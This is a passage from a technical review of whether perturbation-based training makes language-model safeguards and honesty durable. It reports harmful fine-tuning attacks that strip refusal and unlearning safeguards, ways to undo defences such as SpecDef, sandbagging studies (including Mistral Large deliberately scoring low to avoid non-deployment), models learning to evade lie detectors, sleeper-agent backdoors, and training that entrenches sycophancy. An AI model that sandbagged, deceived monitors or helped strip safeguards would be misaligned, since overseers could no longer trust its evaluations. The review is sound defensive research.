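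Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR paper averages its results. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard used the same dataset with different settings. Only two attacks used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Both broke the safeguard but had little effect on the average.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attack ran and kept its other settings fixed. They applied six of the defences described earlier (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr.

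They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (full passes through the data), or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on the four undefended models. At 21 points in each run, the StrongReject grader scored how useful the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests were, from 0 to 1. They measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

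In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first epoch, over about the same period as in the undefended model.

The count of 72 out of 72 doesn't show how much protection was lost, because even a rise of 0.022 counts as erosion. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so by then the defences had almost no effect. The attack doesn't necessarily reduce capability. At the same learning rate, the Vaccine version of Llama-2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its capability score improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

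#### The exceptions

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But its capability started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. A weak model may score low on harmfulness because its answers are poor, even if it no longer refuses. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since VAA on Qwen3 ended with a lower capability of 0.255 and still scored 0.241 for harmfulness. So VAA may have given Zephyr real protection, but few developers would accept the loss of capability.

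In other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model, which is a partial success for the defence. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to roughly the level of guessing. CTRAP is designed to produce this outcome but had little success on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

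#### How far the result goes

Every run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset and training objective. The researchers had to adapt some of the defences. They changed SAM-based unlearning most, because its developers designed it to remove hazardous biology knowledge and here it had to protect refusal. A poor result for the adapted version is therefore weak evidence against the original. The researchers did not test TAR, RepNoise or latent adversarial training.

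The attack also used many more harmful examples than those in some of the original papers. It used 9,000, whereas a 10% harmful share in Booster's main experiments meant 100 out of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Training time alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of results. Three epochs is still a limited attack, so nobody knows whether VAA would have kept protecting Zephyr under longer training.

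Measuring models throughout an attack is useful regardless of the merits of these particular defences. *TamperTest*, a separate testing framework, also measures models throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score.

### Tuning the attack to each model

A real attacker would also adjust the attack to the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six used harmful data in various forms, and one perturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack.

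The search kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the benchmark would have counted broken models as successful attacks. For example, full fine-tuning with no limit cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Every model had at least one attack that raised its StrongReject score above 0.74 within the limit. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts. It averaged 0.84, slightly above ordinary harmful fine-tuning at 0.81 to 0.82. Early tests on larger models gave similar results. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

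Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' developers had released, including one each trained with LAT, ReFAT and TAR. LAT and ReFAT had made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts, but fine-tuning still broke both versions. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from failing to answer in the required format.

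Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three base models themselves. With four of them, including Booster and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Targeted Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models' general ability, but they still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attack.

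These runs used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit a different model, so the researchers also tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. Under the weak attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. But under the full-strength attack, every tuned model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Poor settings therefore explain some of the failures under weak attacks, but not the failures under strong attacks.

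### Why protection inside a radius says little about what lies outside

At best, training against weight perturbations keeps the refusal loss low for every weight change smaller than the radius ρ, but it doesn't limit the loss for larger changes. Two models with the same loss everywhere inside the radius could behave differently just beyond it, with one still refusing and the other complying. Fine-tuning can move a model outside the radius because each step starts where the last one ended, so the steps can add up to a change larger than ρ.

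Shaping the loss near the released weights can still delay the attacker. Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss is no longer than G anywhere within a distance R of those weights. With a step size η, gradient descent moves at most ηG per step, so the number of steps K needed to get out is at least

K ≥ R / (ηG)

If R is 1, G is 0.1 and η is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 1,000 steps. But the attacker chooses η, and can reduce the minimum to 100 steps by making it ten times larger. The Adam optimiser weakens the bound further. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor hardly slows the attacker.

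Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to flat landscapes in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the curvature, and the largest stable step size is roughly one divided by the highest curvature. Flattening the loss on harmful data could therefore help an attacker by allowing larger steps. This objection applies most directly to methods such as Antibody, which flatten that loss on purpose. It applies less to SAM, which usually flattens the loss on refusals, because an attacker has no reason to minimise that loss.

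The same researchers measured how much the learning rate matters. They fine-tuned models to recover hazardous biology knowledge and counted the steps until accuracy on multiple-choice questions passed 60%, stopping after about 510 steps. Most of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last row of the table shows a model that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained on data without hazardous biology text. Each entry is the average of three runs.

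| Safeguard | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO unlearning | 28% | not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 28% | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | not tested | not tested | not reached | 126 |

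All four safeguards added after pretraining look successful at the lowest learning rate, but none lasts 70 steps at the highest. A defender who tested only the lowest rate would be misled. To his credit, the lead researcher, Domenic Rosati, also reports poor results for RepNoise, which he helped develop.

Adding SAM to NPO made the protection last 3 to 17 steps longer, which is within the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they measured accuracy after a short relearning attack. The two results are compatible, because even a brief delay makes a big difference to accuracy if the test stops while the model is still relearning. Together, they suggest that SAM's advantage is short-lived.

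### Is delay worth having?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from their work on TAR that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. Qi and colleagues agree that limited protection can be useful if developers state its limits, and they compare it with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert using common tools for 15 minutes, and its owner can plan around that figure. A safeguard that reliably survived a stated number of fine-tuning steps could be useful in the same way, but only if someone could stop the attacker from training past that number.

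#### A company that controls the fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers chooses the number of steps and the learning rate, can screen the data, and can test the finished model before handing it over. If a job lasts only a few hundred steps, a safeguard that delays harm by a thousand steps is enough. The weak attack in *TamperBench* resembles this case, with a short run and a little harmful data, and it is the attack that the tuned defences helped against.

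Most customers are also not attackers, so a defence that helps only after harmless fine-tuning can still be useful. CRL, one of the five released defences, trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless content. It gave almost no protection against malicious fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model was modestly less harmful, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The company still has to watch for customers who disguise harmful data as harmless, and it can add protections during fine-tuning, such as Antibody's reweighting of examples.

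#### A developer that publishes the weights

A developer that publishes its weights has none of these controls. It commits to a defence before release, and attackers then choose how long to train. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at very little extra cost. Their own 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so the cost for the largest models is unknown.

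The delay also protects the public only until the first attacker succeeds and shares the result, because later users can download the stripped model without doing any fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist. The protection on published weights should therefore be judged by the effort it demands of the most capable person willing to share a stripped copy, who may find it far less of an obstacle than a typical user would.

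#### Could a defender make the delay much longer?

Rosati and colleagues tried to slow fine-tuning almost without limit. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices, which determine how much those matrices can stretch their inputs. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The loss, however, becomes so sharply curved that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to use a standard optimiser to restore hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B had unlearned made the model collapse, usually within about ten steps. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it took a multiplier of 100,000 to make every run collapse.

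However, they also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Reducing the largest singular value from M to the kth root of M takes a model at most about k times as large. To bring it down to some manageable value s, the attacker therefore needs

k = log M / log s

If s is 10, a singular value of 10,000 requires k = 4, and one of 100 million requires k = 8. So when the defender squares the singular value, the attacker only has to double k. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, and the researchers conclude that durable protection will need some other mechanism. Even so, the defender is better off than in the table above, where the attacker only had to raise the learning rate. The attacker now needs specialist knowledge and a larger model, which may be enough to stop accidental or casual misuse.

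### Keeping hazardous material out of pretraining

If post-training mostly teaches a model not to use what it knows, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

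They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through a set of biothreat-related texts, 305 million tokens in all. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, which the researchers describe as more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material. Qi and colleagues had broken RepNoise and TAR in a similar way.

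The 10,000-step figure depends on the test, though. In the relearning table above, a filtered model scored above 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate, about twice as long as TAR lasted. The questions may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of the biology test, so they removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. The filtered model in the table started at 41%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and some of its later improvement may have come from learning such shortcuts. The two teams may also have used different training data, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

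The filtered models still answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering is a weak defence when the model can look things up. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the passage with the question. Casper and colleagues also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

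#### Why this helps less with refusal and honesty

An attacker who wants to restore knowledge that a model lacks needs material containing it. Creating the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests used in this research cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues think that data, more than computing, could become the main obstacle for attackers. Refusal has no comparable protection, because examples of compliance with harmful requests are public, and 64 of them were enough for the attack on Llama-3-70B.

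Filtering pretraining data works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. A model may also need some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and reject it.

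The same reasoning suggests that filtering would do little for honesty, though this was not tested. To lie, a model only needs to know the truth and say something else. A developer cannot remove the truth from the training data without making the model useless, and ordinary text is full of characters and real people who lie. The durability tests described here measured harmful answers and hazardous knowledge, not lying, so how quickly fine-tuning might undo honesty training is unknown.

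## Can perturbations reveal or remove dishonesty?

Most research on perturbations and honesty uses noise to test whether a trained model is hiding an ability or a belief. Far fewer experiments use perturbations during training to change how a model behaves when it has something to hide.

### Exposing sandbagging with random noise

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

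In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise is very unlikely to improve the score much if the model is already doing its best. A sandbagging model does something extra to hold its score down, and noise may disrupt that before it disrupts the underlying ability, in which case the score goes up.

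The researchers drew the noise for each weight from a normal distribution and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They usually repeated this sweep with five sets of noise and measured

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

They made models sandbag in three ways. Some were told to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was told to do its best, but then read a planted note saying that it would not be deployed if it scored above 5% on arithmetic. The table gives some of the results. The normal version of each model had an ordinary prompt, the password, or a note that rewarded high scores.

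| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, normal version | Ratio, sandbagging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
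| DeepSeek Math 7B | School mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | School mathematics | Planted note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio for every combination of model and test. However, the largest ratios partly reflect very low starting scores. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and a model that picks wrong answers on purpose can score much lower. Noise that only made such a model guess at random would therefore raise its score and look like recovered ability.

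Guessing can't explain the mathematics results, because those questions aren't multiple choice. It also can't fully explain the results of another test, in which the researchers told Llama-3-8B to answer no more than a certain percentage of questions correctly. Noise raised the score by more than 10% for every limit below 70%, including limits well above what guessing would achieve.

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting, because nobody had told or trained that model to underperform. It got 66.6% of 30 questions right without noise, and two noisy versions got all 30 right. Its written reasoning without noise included explicit discussion of staying under the threshold, which was absent from the reasoning of the two versions with perfect scores. But the behaviour was already fragile, since deleting a remark in the prompt about its answers being monitored also restored full performance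 without noise.

With five noise runs, a simple classifier given only the improvement ratio was 96% accurate on models left out of its training. A single run was less reliable. The sandbagging model's ratio exceeded the highest ratio from its normal version 82% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on mathematics. The mathematics test requires several steps of written reasoning, which noise can easily disrupt. Tice and colleagues warn that the signal may be weaker still on harder tasks, such as software engineering.

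### Noise against prompting and fine-tuning

None of those models had been built to defeat the test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by having a red team try to mislead a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers and gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

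The blue team lost, classifying one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' activations. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

The researchers tried adding noise, which they call fuzzing, only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They thought it showed promise but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the game's result.

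Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test worked best. It restored full performance in every sandbagger, but it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do. Fine-tuning on answers to other tests did not work, so the tester needs at least one correct answer to the test being used. Noise could still be useful when no correct answer is available.

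A comparison Anthropic published in November 2025 covers lying more broadly. It tested 32 model organisms (models deliberately given a bad behaviour so researchers can study it) that were dishonest in various ways. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, even though the training examples were unrelated to the tests. Adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, did worse than these simple methods.

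Fuzzing was also poor at detecting lies in that comparison, and did worse than asking a model whether its own statement was true. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the original model scored 0.82, and asking a version fine-tuned for honesty scored 0.88.

Steering has worked much better in other studies. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* reports that steering along one honesty direction raised the honesty rate on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%. The same direction raised honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues, who created MASK, also found that editing a model's internal representations could make it more honest. So the poor result in the Anthropic comparison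 may depend on the choice of direction and models.

Steering affects a model only while someone applies it. To keep the model honest without steering, a developer has to change its weights.

### Could an adversary catch deception early?

Preventing deception was one of the original reasons for latent adversarial training (LAT). In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn considered a model that behaves well in training only because it detects that it is being trained. He suspected that an early form of this would be fairly simple, with a part of the network that detects training connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour.

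LAT's adversary could flip that switch during training by editing activations. The model would then misbehave where the trainer could measure it, and the weight updates would make that behaviour less likely. Jermyn thought this had to happen early, because LAT could not make a model safe once it had developed robust deception.

#### Can a small change reach the switch?

The argument assumes that the adversary can flip the switch within its size limit. A made-up example shows what happens if it cannot. Suppose that an activation s controls the bad behaviour, and that

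P(bad) = σ( 2(s − T) )

where T is the threshold at which bad behaviour becomes as likely as not. In ordinary training s is 0, the real trigger sets it to 20, and the adversary can add at most 6. If T is 5, the adversary raises the probability of bad behaviour to 88%, and the trainer can correct it. If T is 10, the adversary raises it only to 0.03%. The trainer sees almost nothing wrong, although the real trigger still makes bad behaviour virtually certain.

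The adversary's objective also matters. An untargeted adversary raises −log(1 − P(bad)), whose slope at s = 0 is 2P(bad). This is practically zero here, so the gradient gives almost no signal to change s. A targeted adversary lowers −log P(bad), whose slope has a size of almost 2, so it moves s directly toward the switch. But with T = 10, it still reaches the perturbation limit before it gets there.

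A single switch may not control dishonesty. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning, which usually had nearly the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty on unrelated subjects. If dishonesty consists of many separate habits, an adversary has to find each of them.

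One steering direction improved honesty in four quite different settings, which suggests that the settings have something in common. This common factor may not be the cause of the lying, though, because pushing a model towards honesty could override several causes at once.

#### Robust, or just harder to attack?

Even if the adversary finds the switch, training may not remove it. Suppose T starts at 5. Training could disconnect s from the bad behaviour, so that no value of s causes it, or it could raise T to 12, which cuts the probability of bad behaviour under attack to about 0.0006%. Both changes reduce the training loss to almost zero, but the real trigger still works with T at 12.

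A commenter on Jermyn's post raised a version of this objection, asking why LAT wouldn't push the model towards "encrypted" internals that the adversary cannot read. Jermyn agreed that LAT pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that training would reach real robustness more easily than encryption. Another commenter pointed out that the encryption doesn't have to be elaborate, since the switch only has to be beyond that particular adversary's ability.

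Jermyn liked the suggestion of making the adversary stronger as the model trains. This would help, but not much if deception appeared suddenly, which he thought was less likely in a model trained from scratch than in one assembled from pretrained parts. Current experiments don't really test the early intervention he had in mind, because researchers apply LAT to models that have finished most of their training.

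### Removing planted backdoors

Backdoors are the best test so far of whether an adversary can activate a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, ordinary adversarial training sometimes strengthened a backdoor. This can happen when training on inputs that resemble the trigger teaches the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers whenever a certain keyword appeared in the prompt. They tried to remove each backdoor with DPO preference training, with and without LAT. The training used a public set of harmless and harmful answers, without the keywords or the answers they produced. With LAT, an adversary edited four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answers. In a second version, the prompts also contained approximate triggers that a red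 team had reconstructed.

The table gives the average safety score a reward model assigns to answers when the real trigger is present. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before removal | DPO | DPO + LAT | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO + LAT with approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
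| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |

On the fifth backdoor, DPO scored −12.7 with or without approximate triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO strengthened the backdoor. LAT with approximate triggers scored 2.4.

DPO with approximate triggers is the closest comparison here to ordinary adversarial training. Adding the approximate triggers to plain DPO helped with two backdoors and made almost no difference to the other three. LAT did far better even without the triggers. This is good evidence that an adversary can reach some backdoors by perturbing activations, and that training against those perturbations weakens the backdoors.

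The backdoors did not disappear completely. Without the trigger, the four models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.3 after DPO with LAT, so the trigger still lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Approximate triggers narrowed the gap to less than a point for three of the models, but it stayed at 3.4 points for ILoveAppleJuice. The reward score doesn't show how often the remaining effect would matter, because it doesn't count harmful answers.

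Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the Sleeper Agents problem. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it used different models and a keyword trigger, which is simpler than a model's conclusion about what year it is.

#### Why honesty is harder than removing a backdoor

The adversary in these experiments was given examples of harmful text as targets. A public dataset can supply these because the text is harmful whichever model produces it. But whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so a trainer has to establish each model's beliefs before choosing a target for the adversary.

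Confirming that a model is lying is difficult even when researchers have trained it to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers built 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning. This only partly solves the problem, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The paper acknowledges that researchers can therefore build model organisms only where the lies are detectable in some setting, which biases the test towards easier cases.

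A planted behaviour may also be easier to remove than one that develops by itself, because fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper", as described earlier. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may recover more easily than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. The same may be true of models with keyword backdoors.

A backdoor is gone when its trigger no longer has any effect, but an honest model has to report its beliefs accurately on subjects and under pressures that never appeared in training, and no single trigger can represent all of those.

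### What happens when training targets a lie detector

Studies of lie detectors offer some evidence on whether models become honest or only harder to catch. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. This reduced deception when the detector caught most lies, when training used answers collected in advance rather than the model's own latest answers, and when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to the original. In other conditions, the model learned to evade the detector.

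Strengthening the KL penalty cut the deception rate from as high as 95% to as low as 25% when the model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a detector that caught about 68% of lies. With a weak penalty, almost all of the model's answers were undetected lies. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that with an extremely weak penalty, the answers became repetitive and formulaic because the model had settled on a minimal pattern that avoided detection.

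LAT should be harder to evade than the detectors in those experiments. Its adversary searches again at every step, so the model can't learn the blind spots of one fixed detector. LAT also doesn't reward undetected lies, whereas the detector experiments rewarded answers that people might prefer even when they were false. But LAT's adversary always works under the same limit on perturbation size and often edits the same layers, so a model could learn to misbehave only outside those limits.

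The KL penalty worked because the original model was honest, and the same penalty would have helped keep a dishonest model dishonest.

### Making bad behaviour more stable

Training for stability can protect whatever behaviour the model already has. This is the entrenchment objection, and it applies in several ways.

Perturbation training can reinforce dishonesty most directly through the training targets. If human raters preferred some confident falsehoods, a preference loss treats those as the better answers, and the min-max objective trains the model to keep giving them under perturbation. The safe-radius formula described earlier also applies to bad behaviour, so if training flattens the loss around a dishonest habit, later correction may have to move the weights further.

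LAT can also stabilise behaviour that its main targets do not cover. Many versions use penalties to preserve a model's answers to ordinary prompts, and these would preserve any misleading answers too.

Perturbation training might make sandbagging harder to detect. The noise test works because sandbagging is more fragile than the ability it hides. If a developer trained the model to give the same answers when its weights were perturbed, the sandbagging might also survive the noise. Nobody seems to have tested this.

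#### Evidence from consistency training

The closest evidence comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across related inputs or repeated attempts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its general loss as

L = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting or processing the same input x, f is the model's answer or internal state, and d measures how much the two results differ. This loss does not require the answer to be good, and it averages over ordinary variations instead of searching for the worst one.

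The researchers applied seven such methods to 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had one of four faults. Some exploited flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), and some agreed with users who were wrong (sycophancy). Others behaved badly in many areas after training on a narrow kind of bad advice (emergent misalignment), and the rest relied on misleading clues in restaurant reviews.

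Activation consistency training, one of the seven, is the most like LAT. It runs the model on a plain prompt and on a version with a misleading addition, such as a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. It then trains the model's activations on the second prompt to match those on the first. Like LAT, this teaches the model to resist a shift in its activations, but the shift comes from a prompt rather than an adversary. Bias-augmented consistency training uses the same pairs but matches the written answers instead of the activations.

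The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, and the number of runs out of 20 in which the rate fell.

| Fault | Matching activations | Runs with a fall | Matching answers | Runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Misleading clues | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

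The same training that nearly always reduced reward hacking usually made sycophancy worse. The other five methods, which train the model on its own answers, had smaller effects in the same directions. They reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy in only 25%.

Africa and Mani explain this by how coherent each fault is. A sycophantic model praises and agrees in much the same way every time, so consistency reinforces its sycophancy. Reward hacking takes many forms that are inconsistent with each other. Africa and Mani found that the answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because a comparison of two models gives little evidence of how one model behaves when perturbed.

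In a control experiment, training models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection for consistency, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average. It lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, whereas having the model revise its own answers raised it by 7.8. So some of the improvement in reward hacking came from further training of any kind, while consistency itself seems more responsible for the rise in sycophancy.

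The effect of consistency training depended on the starting model, as the entrenchment objection predicts. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama-3.1, but hardly changed it in versions that already had instruction and preference training. Earlier researchers had used the two matching methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani point out that those models usually gave good answers to the plain prompts, so there were good answers to copy. Their own sycophantic models often gave bad answers to these prompts.

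Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models. They expect deception to be coherent, like sycophancy, in which case consistency training would strengthen it.

The objection is weaker for ordinary LAT on refusals, where the model trains on correct answers supplied by people rather than on its own. The durability results also limit the objection. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove a safeguard that developers tried to preserve, they can probably remove an entrenched fault too, if somebody has noticed it.

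### The missing test of perturbation training on honesty

No published experiment appears to train a model against worst-case weight or activation perturbations and then measure its honesty on a benchmark such as MASK. The steering experiments edit a model after training, and the backdoor experiments measure harmful answers rather than honesty.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came close to covering this question. In that project, AI agents proposed and tested 1,601 training methods for ten faults, including deception. For deception, the agents tried to improve the scores of Gemma-2-2B, a small 2024 model, on three parts of MASK. The model trained with the leading method also did better than the original model on DeceptionBench, a separate test the agents never saw.

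That shows training can reduce lying under pressure in a small model, but the main results include no score for SAM or LAT on either benchmark. For other faults, the paper highlights training on the model's own corrected answers, preference optimisation, and editing the refusal direction. Chen and colleagues also limited each training run to about 30 minutes on one GPU, which would have discouraged methods with a long inner search.

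A direct test could work as follows:

1. The researchers ask a model a large set of factual questions in a neutral setting, several times each, and keep those on which its answers agree. These answers stand for its beliefs.
2. They write prompts that put pressure on the model to say something else, for instance by making it the spokesperson for a company with a faulty product. Each prompt gets an honest answer that matches the belief and a lie that contradicts it.
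3. They train one copy with ordinary honesty fine-tuning, and others with the same data plus random weight noise, SAM, random activation noise or targeted LAT. The LAT adversary tries to make the lie more likely and the honest answer less likely.
4. They continue the ordinary fine-tuning until its loss on unperturbed examples matches that of the other copies. Otherwise, a more robust copy might simply have learned the honest answers more thoroughly.
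5. They test every copy on MASK and DeceptionBench, and on model organisms with verified beliefs that have gone through the same training.

A version that needs less compute could remove the honesty direction during training, as refusal feature adversarial training does with the refusal direction. The steering results suggest that such a direction exists in at least some models. Anthropic has collected about 200,000 labelled examples of lies and honest statements from eight model families. It drew its examples of factual lies from MASK scenarios, so anyone who trains on them would need a final test other than MASK.

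The researchers would have to measure each model's beliefs again after training. If a model comes to believe a falsehood, repeating it no longer counts as lying, so the model's honesty score could improve while its answers got worse. They should also count evasive answers separately, because a model can avoid lying by declining every awkward question.

Researchers could test for entrenchment by giving some models a dishonest habit that the honesty data does not cover, then applying the same five kinds of training. If perturbation training entrenches the habit, the perturbation-trained copies should need more corrective fine-tuning to lose it than the copy with ordinary training. Repeating the experiment with a sandbagging model would show whether weight noise can still expose the sandbagging.

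## What does perturbation training cost in compute, capability and usefulness?

Perturbation training uses more compute than ordinary alignment training, and it can make the model less capable or too quick to refuse. The extra compute is easier to measure than these effects and is usually the smaller problem. Most of these methods discard the perturbations after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

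### The work in one update

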